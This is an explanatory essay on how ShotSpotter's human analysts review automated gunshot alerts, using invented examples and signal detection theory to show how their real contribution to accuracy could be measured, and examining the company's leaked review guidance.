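# Human review of automated acoustic alerts, and whether the reviewers' accuracy is tested

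## How an acoustic alert reaches a human analyst

Acoustic gunshot detection alerts police to gunfire without waiting for somebody to phone. Microphones on rooftops and lamp posts pick up loud bangs, and software works out where each bang came from and what it probably was. In some systems the software then sends an alert directly to dispatchers and patrol officers. In others a person, the analyst, first listens to the recording and decides whether it was a gunshot. Officers may drive to a street expecting an armed suspect because of that decision, so it matters how often analysts are right and whether anybody tests them.

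The largest system with analysts is ShotSpotter, a product of the American company SoundThinking. According to SoundThinking's *2025 Environmental, Social & Governance Report* (2026), ShotSpotter covered 1,093 square miles in 178 cities and at 22 universities and corporations, and the company published 200,876 alerts in 2025, or about 550 a day. It published 291,726 in 2021, according to a news digest from NCJA, an American criminal justice association. Chicago, one of the two largest customers, did not renew its contract in 2024, which presumably explains some of the fall. Analysts judge more sounds than these counts suggest, because they also listen to sounds they dismiss.

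### How the analysts came in

ShotSpotter began without analysts to review its alerts. In *Gunshot Detection Systems*, a survey of the technology, the engineers Hansen and Bořil (2021) date the first installation to Redwood City, California, in 1996. When researchers ran a field trial there the following year, the server sent its alerts straight to the customer's console, and whoever sat there had to decide what to make of them.

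SoundThinking says it reached only about 20 cities in its first 15 years. In 2010 it hired its present chief executive, Ralph Clark, who began selling the system as a subscription instead of as hardware and brought the human review of possible gunshots in-house, at a central Incident Review Center. Until then, people outside the company did any checking, which in practice must have meant dispatchers and police officers. The change moved the decision from people who knew the neighbourhood to reviewers who listen to sounds from every customer city and may never have seen any of those cities.

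The center now runs day and night from Fremont, California, and Washington, DC. It is less clear how firmly the company is committed to keeping people in this role. In his letter in the 2025 report, Clark promises human judgment in the loop "where practical", while in the press release for the same report he promises it "on critical decisions" (SoundThinking, 2026). Both remarks concern the company's use of AI in general, not ShotSpotter specifically.

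### From the bang to the alert

SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes in fair detail what happens after a bang inside the coverage area.

The company typically installs 15 to 25 sensors per square mile. Each sensor filters out background noise such as traffic and wind and reacts to impulsive sounds, which start suddenly and end quickly. It measures the sound's sharpness, strength, duration, and how fast it rises and dies away. It sends these measurements to the company's servers, along with the sensor's position and the exact time and angle at which the sound arrived.

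One sensor cannot place the source. The server therefore checks whether three or more sensors picked up the same impulse, and if they did, it calculates the location from the differences in arrival time and the angles (engineers call this multilateration). Sound travels at about 340 metres per second. If the bang reaches sensor A half a second before it reaches sensor B, the source must be 170 metres closer to A than to B. In general,

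$$d_B - d_A = c\,(t_B - t_A),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the distances from the source to the two sensors, $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the arrival times and $c$ is the speed of sound. The points that satisfy this equation for one pair of sensors form a curve, a branch of a hyperbola. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the source lies where the curves cross. Sometimes they cross twice, and then the angle of arrival or a fourth sensor can settle the matter. On average six to eight sensors take part. The method needs clocks that agree very closely, and in the versions that Hansen and Bořil describe, which go up to 2017, the sensors and the server all keep GPS time.

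Next the software gives the sound a machine label, such as gunfire or firecracker, based on the pulse features, the distance from the source and a comparison with a database of earlier sounds. SoundThinking keeps adding data to that database from incidents its analysts have reviewed. If the software learns from the analysts' past decisions, it can repeat their habitual mistakes, so agreement between the software and an analyst is weaker evidence that the label is correct than agreement between independent judges would be.

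The event then goes to a human analyst. For BBC News' *Inside the controversial US gunshot-detection firm*, a reporter sat beside one at work, a former teacher named Ginger Ammon. When a ping signals a new event, Ammon plays the recording, studies the waveform (a graph of the sound over time), and checks how many sensors picked up the sound and whether they form a directional pattern. If she decides it was gunfire, she clicks a button and the alert goes to the police. If not, she dismisses the event. Analysts can also override the machine label and add a note that there may be several shooters or an automatic weapon. The published alert gives dispatchers and officers a dot on a map, a street address, the time, the number of shots and a snippet of the audio.

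SoundThinking puts the whole process at about 45 seconds in its annual report, and at less than 60 seconds in its *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*, which counts from the shot itself. Within that minute, the sound has to travel to the sensors, the server has to locate and classify it, and the audio has to reach the review center, so the analyst has only the remaining time to review it.

The company told the news agency AP in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90 percent of the time, but it did not answer when AP later asked whether this was still true. The BBC's reporter got the impression that disagreement was common, and Ammon told him that she doesn't look at the software's classification because she is busy with the sensor patterns. These accounts are compatible, since one disagreement in ten is enough for a visitor to notice. But the agreement rate doesn't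 show who was right when reviewers and software disagreed, or whether both were sometimes wrong when they agreed.

### What the software removes first

Analysts do not review every sound that the system locates, and the company's accounts of what the software filters out do not quite match. In 2021 SoundThinking, then called ShotSpotter, sued the media company VICE for defamation and described its process in the complaint. Early in the complaint, the company says that the software filters out noises "likely to be fireworks and helicopters" and that the rest go to human reviewers. A few pages later, it says that analysts working on live alerts review only the sounds that the software has classified as likely gunfire. In its annual report for 2025, the company says that the software removes only what is "obviously non-gunfire" and that analysts receive everything else.

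These are different filters. A bang that the software rates as probably a firecracker, though not obviously one, would be filtered out under both versions in the complaint but would reach an analyst under the 2025 version. A bang that resembles nothing in particular would reach an analyst under the first and third versions but not the second. The company may have loosened the filter between 2021 and 2025, or the lawyers who drafted the complaint may have summarised it imprecisely. The staff paper for the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025) with SoundThinking states that an employee manually reviews "all activations", which fits the other accounts only if an activation is a sound that has already passed the filter.

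Analysts cannot recover a real gunshot that the software has already removed. The filter also determines the mix of sounds they review. With a strict filter, they receive mostly gunfire and an occasional firecracker, but they have to do much more of the sorting themselves if the filter is loose.

### Why gunfire is hard to recognise

A gunshot can make two sounds. Gas bursting out of the barrel makes the muzzle blast, which lasts four to five milliseconds according to Hansen and Bořil, and a bullet that flies faster than sound also makes a shock wave. The sound varies with the gun, the length of its barrel and the ammunition, so gunshots have no single acoustic signature. The gunshot measurements that Hansen and Bořil reproduce range from 152 to 163 decibels, well above the pain threshold of 120. But loudness at the sensor depends on distance, so a firecracker next to a sensor can register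 as strongly as a pistol several streets away.

Firecrackers and car backfires are explosions that produce a short, abrupt pulse, so they resemble a gunshot on the features that the sensors measure. Echoes from buildings make shots harder to identify. If the sound also reaches a sensor by reflecting off a wall, and that path is 17 metres longer than the direct one, a second bang arrives 50 milliseconds after the first, a delay about ten times as long as the muzzle blast. With several walls nearby, one shot can be mistaken for a burst, or blur into something that does not sound much like a shot. Weather and the placement of the sensors also change the recording.

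ICJIA's *Police Technology*, an overview from a state research body in Illinois, says that fireworks, backfires and helicopters cause false reports and that human review can reduce the problem. It also says the system generally misses shots fired indoors, into cars, among many tall buildings, through a silencer or inches from the victim. Analysts can't correct these misses because they have nothing to listen to.

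### Systems with and without analysts

Human review is a selling point. Sacramento's staff compared ShotSpotter with a competing system that would identify shots using only artificial intelligence and alert the police immediately. They counted ShotSpotter's manual review in its favour because they expected it to make false alerts less likely. That is a reasonable expectation, but it depends on the analysts' accuracy, and a city needs evidence of that accuracy to know how much the review helps.

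It is less clear whether other vendors use human reviewers. *Gunshot Detection*, an overview by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes people with headphones checking ShotSpotter's matches, but it mentions no such people in its entries for three other products. One is Boomerang, made by the defence contractor Raytheon, which can be mounted on a vehicle and has been used by US forces in Afghanistan. Another comes from the start-up Aegis and relies more heavily on artificial intelligence and on recognising guns by sight. The third is Raven, from Flock Safety, a company better known for its licence plate readers. The omission is only weak evidence that these products lack human review, and it remains uncertain whether a person at Flock listens to a Raven recording before the police get the alert.

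Guariglia (2025), in *Flock's Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices*, reported in October 2025 that Flock was rolling out audio detection of "human distress" for Raven. SoundThinking says ShotSpotter does not and will not listen for voices. A judgement about a scream, whether made by a person or by software, looks harder to check than one about a suspected gunshot, because a scream leaves no shell casings behind.

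### Measuring accuracy

Measuring the accuracy of these steps requires known truth, meaning independent knowledge of what made each sound. Testers have this when, for instance, they fire the gun themselves. They can then count how many sounds were classified correctly and incorrectly. The numbers below are invented. They follow 2,000 sounds that a system has located through a software filter and then an analyst's review.

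| What made the sound | Located by the system | Forwarded by the software | Published by the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Something else | 1,500 | 600 | 60 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,050 | 465 |

Sensitivity is the share of real gunshots that end up classed as gunfire. The false-alarm rate is the share of other sounds that end up classed as gunfire. Precision is the share of published alerts that were really gunfire, which here is 405 of 465, or 87 percent. The base rate is the share of real gunshots among all the sounds being judged.

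Each of these depends on whose work one is measuring. For the software, counting a forwarded sound as one classed as possible gunfire, sensitivity is 450 out of 500, or 90 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 600 out of 1,500, or 40 percent. The analyst never meets the 950 sounds that the software removed. Of the 450 gunshots that do arrive, the analyst publishes 405, a sensitivity of 90 percent, and of the 600 other sounds the analyst publishes 60, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The two together publish 405 of the original 500 gunshots and 60 of the original 1,500 other sounds, so the combined sensitivity is 81 percent and the combined false-alarm rate is 4 percent. The base rate changes on the way as well, from 25 percent among the located sounds to 43 percent among those that the analyst hears. (Gunshots that too few sensors picked up are not in the table at all, and counting them would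 lower the combined sensitivity further.)

Most published figures, including the 97 percent accuracy that SoundThinking claims for 2019 to 2021, describe the whole system rather than the analysts alone. If stricter software forwarded only 405 gunshots and 60 other sounds, and an analyst approved all of them without listening, the police would receive the same 465 alerts as before, with the same precision of 87 percent. But this analyst would have a false-alarm rate of 100 percent and contribute nothing. Telling the two analysts apart requires knowing which sounds reached them, which ones they dismissed, and what those sounds really were.

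## How a human check changes the accuracy of the whole system

In the simplest kind of human check, the analyst can reject the machine's alerts but cannot add any. The machine forwards the sounds it has labelled gunfire, the analyst publishes or dismisses each one, and nobody listens to the rest. Police therefore receive an alert only when the machine and the analyst both classify a sound as gunfire. Doctors do the same when they order a second test only for patients who tested positive on the first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the AND rule and sets out its arithmetic, which applies unchanged to gunshot alerts.

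### An analyst who can only reject

Let $S_M$ and $F_M$ be the machine's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and let $S_A$ and $F_A$ be the analyst's, counted on forwarded sounds only. A gunshot has to get past both of them to become an alert, and so does a firecracker. The combined rates are therefore products:

$$S = S_M \times S_A, \qquad F = F_M \times F_A.$$

If $b$ is the base rate among all the sounds that the machine judges, precision follows from these two:

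$$\text{precision} = \frac{bS}{bS + (1-b)F}.$$

In an invented example, a machine processes 10,000 sounds, of which 1,000 are gunshots. It has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, so it forwards 950 gunshots and 1,800 other sounds. If these alerts went straight to the police, about two in three would be false.

| Who decides | Gunshots published | Other sounds published | Sensitivity | Precision |
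|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 950 | 1,800 | 95% | 34.5% |
| Machine, then an analyst at 0.95 and 0.10 | 902.5 | 180 | 90.25% | 83.4% |
| Machine, then an analyst at 0.95 and 0.30 | 902.5 | 540 | 90.25% | 62.6% |
| Machine, then a perfect analyst | 950 | 0 | 95% | 100% |

Both fallible analysts greatly improve precision, but each rejects 47 or 48 gunshots that the machine had caught. Analysts who can only reject alerts cannot add gunshots the machine missed, so unless they are perfect, the system will catch fewer gunshots with them than without them. Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series* describes the same trade-off for vets, who test in series when they need to be sure that an animal that tests positive has the disease, and accept that they will miss more infections.

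Theoretical work often assumes a perfect analyst, like the one in the last row. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which works out which cases a classifier should pass to people, assumes that the human reviewers are always right and leaves imperfect ones to future work. That is defensible in a study of the classifier. But a city that buys a system because a person checks the alerts is paying for the difference between the rows, which this assumption removes.

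An analyst's review multiplies the odds that an alert is real by the analyst's sensitivity divided by their false-alarm rate. In the example, the forwarded sounds contain 0.53 gunshots for every sound that is not a gunshot. An analyst with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 multiplies these odds by 9.5, which gives about 5 real alerts for each false one. If the false-alarm rate is 0.30 instead, the factor is 3.2, which gives 1.7 real alerts for each false one. An analyst who tossed a coin for every sound would have a factor of 1, which would leave precision unchanged and lose half the gunshots.

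Precision also depends on the base rate, which the analyst does not control. If only 100 of the 10,000 sounds were gunshots, as might happen around the Fourth of July, the same machine and the better of the two fallible analysts would publish about 90 gunshots and 198 other sounds. Precision would fall from 83 to 31 percent, although neither had become any worse at the job. A customer who judged the analysts by the share of alerts that turned out to be real would wrongly conclude that their work had deteriorated.

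### When analyst and machine make the same mistakes

The multiplication only works if the analyst's rates were measured on sounds the software forwarded. It would be easier to test analysts on a general collection of bangs and multiply those rates instead. Ausvet's *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, an online calculator for animal health work, does this and states the assumption that justifies it, which is that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity whatever the other test's result. This assumption is doubtful for gunshots, because the firecrackers that get past the software are the ones most like gunfire, and they probably sound more like gunfire to a person too.

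Suppose that an analyst who listened to all 9,000 of the other sounds would mistake 900 of them for gunshots, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. How many of those 900 are among the 1,800 that the machine forwards? If the errors are independent, a tenth of the 1,800 will fool the analyst, which is 180. If the same sounds fool them both as far as possible, all 900 are in the forwarded pile and the analyst publishes half of it. In between, the number depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of errors:

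$$F = F_M F_A' + \rho\sqrt{F_M(1-F_M)\,F_A'(1-F_A')} = 0.02 + 0.12\rho,$$

where $F_A'$ is the analyst's false-alarm rate on all the other sounds, forwarded or not. The next table also applies the correlation to missed gunshots, with an analyst who would recognise 95 percent of all gunshots.

| Correlation between errors | Gunshots published | Other sounds published | Analyst's false-alarm rate on forwarded sounds | Precision |
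|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 902.5 | 180 | 10% | 83.4% |
| 0.25 | 914 | 450 | 25% | 67.0% |
| 0.5 | 926 | 720 | 40% | 56.3% |
| As high as possible | 950 | 900 | 50% | 51.4% |

This analyst is equally accurate on the general collection of bangs in every row, but the precision gained from the check falls from 49 points in the top row to 17 in the bottom row. Shared errors slightly reduce the number of detected gunshots that the analyst wrongly rejects, because some of the gunshots the analyst would have rejected are also missed by the machine and never reach review.

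Correlations of this size do occur in practice. Fanshawe and colleagues analyse data from Oxford on 1,309 patients with symptoms who took a stool test for hidden blood twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, the first test was wrongly positive for 129 and the second for 111. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did, and the correlation was 0.48. The second test had a false-alarm rate of 8.5 percent overall and 49 percent among the people the first test had wrongly flagged. This comparison is extreme because the same test was repeated, and a patient who bleeds for some harmless reason may well bleed again. An analyst listening to a recording is at least using a different method from the software.

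Most evidence on how far people and software share their mistakes comes from studies of images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at spotting synthetic images made to look like legal evidence. Over 999 images, the models' successes and failures correlated strongly with one another (0.66 to 0.84) and only weakly with people's (0.26 to 0.34). *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that an image classifier gained more potential accuracy from a human partner than from a second, more accurate machine, because the human made different errors. So a person can be a useful check without being better than the machine. But the correlations between people and models in the first study were still above zero, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which covers tasks ranging from deepfakes to criminal rearrest, also found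 that people and machines agreed more often than their accuracies alone would produce. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the analyst's false-alarm rate on forwarded sounds from 10 to 28 percent.

These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to gunfire. ShotSpotter's analysts listen to the audio and look at the waveform and the sensor pattern, while the software works from measurements of the pulse, so they should make some different errors. But both depend on the same microphones and the same echoes, and the software learns from a database that includes the analysts' earlier decisions. Analysts could also see the software's confidence rating until June 2022, when the company stopped showing it to them, according to the Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*. *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*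 (Elvers and Elrif, 1997) tested people working alongside an automated alarm and found that the more their information overlapped with the alarm's, the worse the pair did at detection.

### An analyst who can override in both directions

ShotSpotter's analysts have more power than the analyst in these examples, because they can override the machine label in both directions, as Associated Press' *4 Takeaways* (2021) describes. The best-known override went upwards. In 2020 the software labelled a sound in Chicago a firecracker with 98 percent confidence, an analyst relabelled it a gunshot, and prosecutors later used the alert in a murder case that a judge dismissed for lack of evidence. (The case also suggests that the software's filter was fairly loose at the time. If a firecracker at 98 percent still reached an analyst, it is hard to see what the filter would have removed as a probable firecracker.)

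An upward override can rescue a gunshot that the machine missed, so combined sensitivity can now exceed the machine's. Write $r$ for the share of missed gunshots that the analyst rescues and $u$ for the share of correctly labelled other sounds that the analyst wrongly upgrades. Then

$$S = S_M S_A + (1-S_M)\,r, \qquad F = F_M F_A + (1-F_M)\,u.$$

In the example of 10,000 sounds, the analyst with rates of 0.95 and 0.10 could also review the 7,250 that the machine labelled as something other than gunshots. Only 50 of them are gunshots. If the analyst correctly relabels 60 percent of those and wrongly relabels 2 percent of the rest as gunshots, the police get 30 more real alerts and 144 more false ones. Sensitivity rises from 90.25 to 93.25 percent, and precision drops from 83 to 74 percent. The analyst is very accurate on these sounds by ordinary standards, but only 17 percent of the new alerts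 are right because there were so few gunshots to find. The police and the city should decide whether 30 more gunshots are worth 144 wasted trips, and they should know both figures when they do.

How much an analyst with both powers adds to overall accuracy, meaning the share of all sounds classed correctly, turns out to depend on two numbers. Assume two classes, gunfire and everything else. Where analyst and machine agree, they are right together or wrong together and the analyst has changed nothing. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let $d$ be the share of sounds on which they disagree and $q$ the share of those disagreements in which the analyst is right. The analyst corrects a share $dq$ of all sounds and spoils a share $d(1-q)$, so

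$$\text{gain in accuracy} = dq - d(1-q) = d(2q-1).$$

In the example just given, the analyst overrides the machine on 18.4 percent of sounds and is right in 89.6 percent of those cases. These overrides raise accuracy by 14.6 points, from 81.5 to 96.1 percent.

For ShotSpotter, the agreement rate that the company gave AP in 2021 puts $d$ at about 0.10. Everything then depends on $q$:

| Share of disagreements in which the analyst is right | Change in accuracy |
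|---|---|
| 100% | +10 points |
| 90% | +8 points |
| 70% | +4 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −4 points |
| 0% | −10 points |

The analysts may make the system up to ten points more accurate or up to ten points less. The bottom of the table is very unlikely, since the analysts would have to be wrong every time they overruled the software. A value of $q$ between 50 and 90 percent seems plausible, but that range includes both a useless check and a very good one. Tom Chittum, then the company's vice president of analytics and forensic services, told Associated Press that the company's data "proves that human review adds value, accuracy and consistency". A value for $q$, with the method behind it, would have been better evidence than his statement.

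Nor does a high agreement rate mean that either of them is accurate. Two judges who are each right on 95 percent of sounds, and whose errors are independent, agree on 90.5 percent. Two judges who are each right on only 70 percent can agree just as often if they mostly fail together: both are right on 65 percent of the sounds, both are wrong on 25, and they split the last 10 evenly. Researchers who compare people with image-recognition software ran into this problem, and *Beyond accuracy* (2020) deals with it by using Cohen's kappa, which *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) writes as

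$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both judges are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. For the 95 percent judges, kappa is about zero. The 70 percent judges would agree on 58 percent of items if their errors were independent, but their kappa is 0.76, which means that they share most of their mistakes. The agreement rate is not enough to calculate kappa for ShotSpotter, because $c_{\text{exp}}$ depends on the two accuracies, which can only be measured on sounds whose source is known.

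The 2021 figure has two further weaknesses. First, analysts could see the machine's rating at that time, so their judgments were not independent of it. In a reply to an AP story that August, SoundThinking wrote that the reviewer "checks the machine-determined probability that it was gunfire", though it added that this probability does not decide whether an alert goes out. Second, ShotSpotter uses more than two classes. If the company counts a change from thunder to fireworks as a disagreement, some of the 10 percent had no effect on any alert, and in other cases both machine and analyst may have been wrong. The true range would then be narrower than ten points either way.

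### Ability and threshold

An analyst's sensitivity and false-alarm rate both depend on how well the analyst can tell gunshots from other bangs and how sure the analyst wants to be before publishing an alert. An analyst who publishes at the slightest suspicion will catch nearly every gunshot, even with ordinary hearing, but will also send police to many firecrackers.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates the two. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes an observer who combines all the evidence into one number, which is higher on average when the signal is present but varies from one occasion to the next. For an analyst, the number would be how much a sound resembles gunfire overall. The theory assumes that this number follows one bell curve for gunshots and another, equally wide, for other sounds. The distance between the two peaks,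 in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d prime", unrelated to the $d$ above) and measures how well the analyst can tell gunshots from other sounds. The analyst says "gunfire" whenever the number exceeds a threshold $c$.

With the peak for other sounds at 0 and the peak for gunshots at $d'$, the two rates are

$$\text{hits} = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad \text{false alarms} = \Phi(-c),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and "hits" is the theory's word for sensitivity. At $d' = 2$, an analyst who heard one gunshot and one other sound and had to say which was which would be right 92 percent of the time. The neutral threshold lies halfway between the peaks, at 1. The following table shows what happens when an analyst with this ability moves the threshold half a unit either way, using the 950 gunshots and 1,800 other sounds that the machine forwarded earlier.

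| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Gunshots published | Other sounds published | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit higher (1.5) | 69% | 7% | 657 | 120 | 84.5% |
| Neutral (1.0) | 84% | 16% | 799 | 286 | 73.7% |
| Half a unit lower (0.5) | 93% | 31% | 887 | 555 | 61.5% |

The analyst's ear is the same in all three rows. Anyone who looked only at hits would promote the person in the bottom row, and anyone who looked only at precision would promote the one at the top. To recover ability from test results, a tester converts both rates into positions on the bell curve and subtracts:

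$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. Applied to the two fallible analysts from the start, who had the same sensitivity of 0.95, this gives 2.9 for the one with a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and 2.2 for the one with 0.30. Those two really do differ in ability.

Where should the threshold be? There is no single right place, since it depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. For an observer who wants the best result on average, Landy derives

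$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{other})}{P(\text{gunshot})} + \ln\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right].$$

He writes the costs as differences between the values of right and wrong answers. The forwarded sounds include 1.9 other sounds per gunshot, so if both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 1.32, slightly stricter than neutral. The threshold of 0.5 in the bottom row is best if a missed gunshot is about five times as bad as a false alert. Many police chiefs would say it is, but many residents of the streets where officers arrive expecting a gunman might disagree. Analysts have to use some threshold, and ShotSpotter's operations document includes an instruction to avoid "probable gunfire" as an answer, which forces them to classify every doubtful sound as either gunfire or not.

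People don't set their thresholds where the formula puts them. Landy reports that observers usually shift them in the right direction when base rates or payoffs are lopsided, but not far enough, and that they do particularly badly when the base rate is far from one half. There are also doubts about the model itself, since the bell curves may not have the assumed shape and an observer's threshold can drift during a session. But even if the curves are wrong in every detail, a higher hit rate doesn't prove that an observer is better at telling signals from noise.

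Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the theory applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person responding to an automated alarm and found that the alarm threshold that works best for the machine alone is not the best one for the combined system.

The invented machine's rates of 0.95 and 0.20 correspond to a $d'$ of about 2.5, and on its own it makes 1,850 errors in 10,000 sounds. A much stricter threshold would cut that to about 510, the fewest possible for the machine alone, but the machine would then miss 360 gunshots. A reject-only analyst can correct the machine's false alarms but not its misses, because the analyst never hears the sounds it missed. With an analyst whose rates are 0.95 and 0.10, the strict version therefore ends with about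 407 errors, while the original, looser version ends with 278. The looser version also gives the analyst 2,750 sounds to review instead of about 790. If the extra load makes the analyst hurried or careless, the advantage shrinks, so Sorkin and Woods advise setting the machine with the operator's workload in mind.

### What a test would have to measure

Geoffrey Morrison, a British forensic voice scientist, put the basic question to AP: "Would the ShotSpotter system plus the reviewer outperform the system alone?" To answer it with two classes, testers need eight counts, one for each combination of true source, machine label and analyst's decision. For the example with overrides in both directions they are these:

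| Machine label | Analyst's decision | Really gunshots | Really something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunfire | Gunfire | 902.5 | 180 |
| Gunfire | Something else | 47.5 | 1,620 |
| Something else | Gunfire | 30 | 144 |
| Something else | Something else | 20 | 7,056 |

These counts are enough to calculate every quantity discussed so far, including the machine's rates, the analyst's rates on each pile, the correlation between their errors, $d$, $q$ and $d'$. Without the machine label, the table cannot separate the analyst's contribution from the machine's. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend publishing a full cross-table like this for any sequence of tests, which takes no extra work once the data exist. But companies seldom release such data. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* had to do without verified labels because systems with human review are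 usually proprietary.

Testers would also want separate counts for each analyst. Suppose two analysts each have a $d'$ of 2, but one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other 1.5. Their average rates are 81 percent hits and 19 percent false alarms, which gives a $d'$ of 1.77, lower than either analyst's actual value. The average also hides that a gunshot's chance of reaching the police depends on which analyst is on shift.

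The number of test sounds also matters, and gunshots are usually scarce. In the Oxford data, the first test found 9 of 10 cancers, a sensitivity of 90 percent, but with only ten cases the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 56 to nearly 100 percent. The same interval would apply to an analyst who recognised 9 of 10 gunshots on a test, so the analyst's true sensitivity could be excellent or barely better than a coin flip.

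The counts for dismissed events, in the second and fourth rows, are the hardest to obtain. Police go where published alerts send them and may find shell casings there, or someone setting off firecrackers, but no alert sends them to the scene of a dismissed event. If customers check only published alerts, four of the eight counts are missing and sensitivity can't be estimated, because the same published alerts could occur with 67 wrongly dismissed gunshots or with 600. Fanshawe and colleagues call this partial verification and warn that unadjusted accuracy figures from such data are biased. Customers can complain about a shooting for which they got no alert, but only if they hear about it. SoundThinking's own accuracy figure relies on errors that clients report, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*.

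Random spot checks of dismissed events would find few missed gunshots. In the example, 67.5 of about 8,740 dismissed events were gunshots, fewer than one in a hundred, and nearly half of all random samples of 100 would contain none. It would be more efficient to check the second row, where the analyst overruled a machine label of gunfire, because about one in 35 of those events was a gunshot. Someone would still have to determine what made each sound, perhaps months later and from the recording alone. Testers can avoid this problem by firing shots themselves or adding recordings of known origin to the analysts' queue, because they already know what made each sound.

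## What documents and testimony show about how analysts decide

Most of what outsiders know about the analysts' instructions comes from one internal document and the reporters who obtained it. David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of ShotSpotter's review centers, wrote the 19-page document in 2021. ShotSpotter argued for more than a year in a Chicago court case that it was a trade secret. The Associated Press described the document in January 2023, after it was no longer under a protective order. AP quotes fragments that show which factors analysts consider, but not how much each one counts.

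### The instructions

Valdez told analysts to listen to the recording and check the software's finding against a series of factors. These included whether the sound had the cadence of gunfire, whether the audio pattern looked like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether there was "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". The Christmas tree presumably refers to a waveform that is tallest at the start and tapers off as the bang fades into echoes.

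The two acoustic signs are reasonable but limited. Cadence probably helps when there are several bangs, because a person pulling a trigger tends to produce a more even series than a string of firecrackers. The tapering shape should rule out a helicopter, but not a firecracker, which also starts abruptly and fades. A single shot has no cadence, so neither sign is much use for a lone bang that might be a pistol or a firecracker, which is the kind of sound a city most needs an analyst to judge.

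For such sounds, analysts have to rely on their ears. Valdez wrote that audio can be so compelling for gunfire that it may "override all other characteristics". AP quotes no similar rule for audio that sounds compellingly like fireworks. If the document's other pages contain none, it lets analysts publish a sound as gunfire against the evidence of the waveform and sensors, but does not give them the same freedom to dismiss one. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics at Montana State University, read the document for AP, and the guidance worried him. He said some recordings are obviously gunshots, but others are just a series of pings, "and you can convince yourself it is a gunshot."

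The "100% certainty" factor sounds very strict. Nobody could apply it literally to sounds that overlap, and even 99 percent would be costly. Take the 950 gunshots and 1,800 other sounds that the invented machine forwarded earlier, and an analyst with a $d'$ of 2. In the signal detection model, a sound that resembles gunfire to degree $x$ multiplies the odds of gunfire by $e^{d'x - d'^2/2}$. The analyst therefore reaches odds of 99 to 1 only when

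$$\frac{950}{1800}\,e^{2x-2} = 99, \qquad \text{so } x \approx 3.6.$$

Gunshots average 2 on this scale, and only about 5 percent of them score above 3.6, so the analyst would publish about 50 of the 950. An analyst with a $d'$ of 2.9 would publish about 350. To publish only when 99 percent certain and still catch 95 percent of the gunshots, an analyst would need a $d'$ of 5.3. Customers would soon complain if a company missed most shootings. So either ShotSpotter's analysts are far better at telling gunshots from other bangs than anyone in these examples, or they often feel certain when the odds don't justify it. The second explanation is more ordinary, but we could only find out which is right by testing the analysts on sounds whose sources are known.

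### Why there is no "probable gunfire"

The New York Police Department had asked ShotSpotter to classify alerts only as gunfire or non-gunfire, not as "probable gunfire". In a section of the document titled "Adopting a New York State of Mind", Valdez presented this as good practice. He wrote that the rule teaches reviewers to be "decisive and accurate", and that its purpose is to avoid "a doubtful publication".

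It is easy to see why a police department would want this, since a dispatcher has to send a car or not send one. But taking away the middle category doesn't make the analyst any better at recognising gunshots. Suppose an analyst hears 100 sounds in a month that each seem 60 percent likely to be gunfire, and suppose that estimate is right. With a middle category, the police get 100 alerts marked as doubtful and can respond accordingly. Without one, they get either 100 alerts marked as gunfire, 40 of them false, or nothing at all, and 60 real shootings go unreported. In both cases the analyst knew something useful, namely that the sound was doubtful, and the police never learn it. (A tester would lose something too. Graded answers show whether an analyst's errors cluster among the sounds the analyst was unsure about.)

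Experts told AP that this guidance, combined with the time pressure, could push analysts towards calling a sound a gunshot on weak evidence. The wording about removing doubtful publications and the demand for certainty point towards the opposite decision. A conscientious analyst could read the instructions either way, and two analysts on the same shift might well disagree.

Geoffrey Morrison, the forensic voice scientist, objected to the deadline, saying, "You're not giving your humans much time." The company answered that human review is a positive check on the algorithm and that the "plain-language" document reflects the high standards of accuracy its reviewers must meet. Its chief executive, Ralph Clark, had said in 2021 that anything the company puts out as a gunshot "has to have eyes and ears on it". High standards are compatible with a short deadline, but they describe only what the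 analysts should achieve.

### The June 2022 change

The document also let analysts consider whether the software had "high confidence" that a sound was a gunshot. ShotSpotter told AP that it removed the confidence rating from analysts' screens in June 2022 so that they would focus on other elements, which it called "more highly correlated to accurate human-trained assessment".

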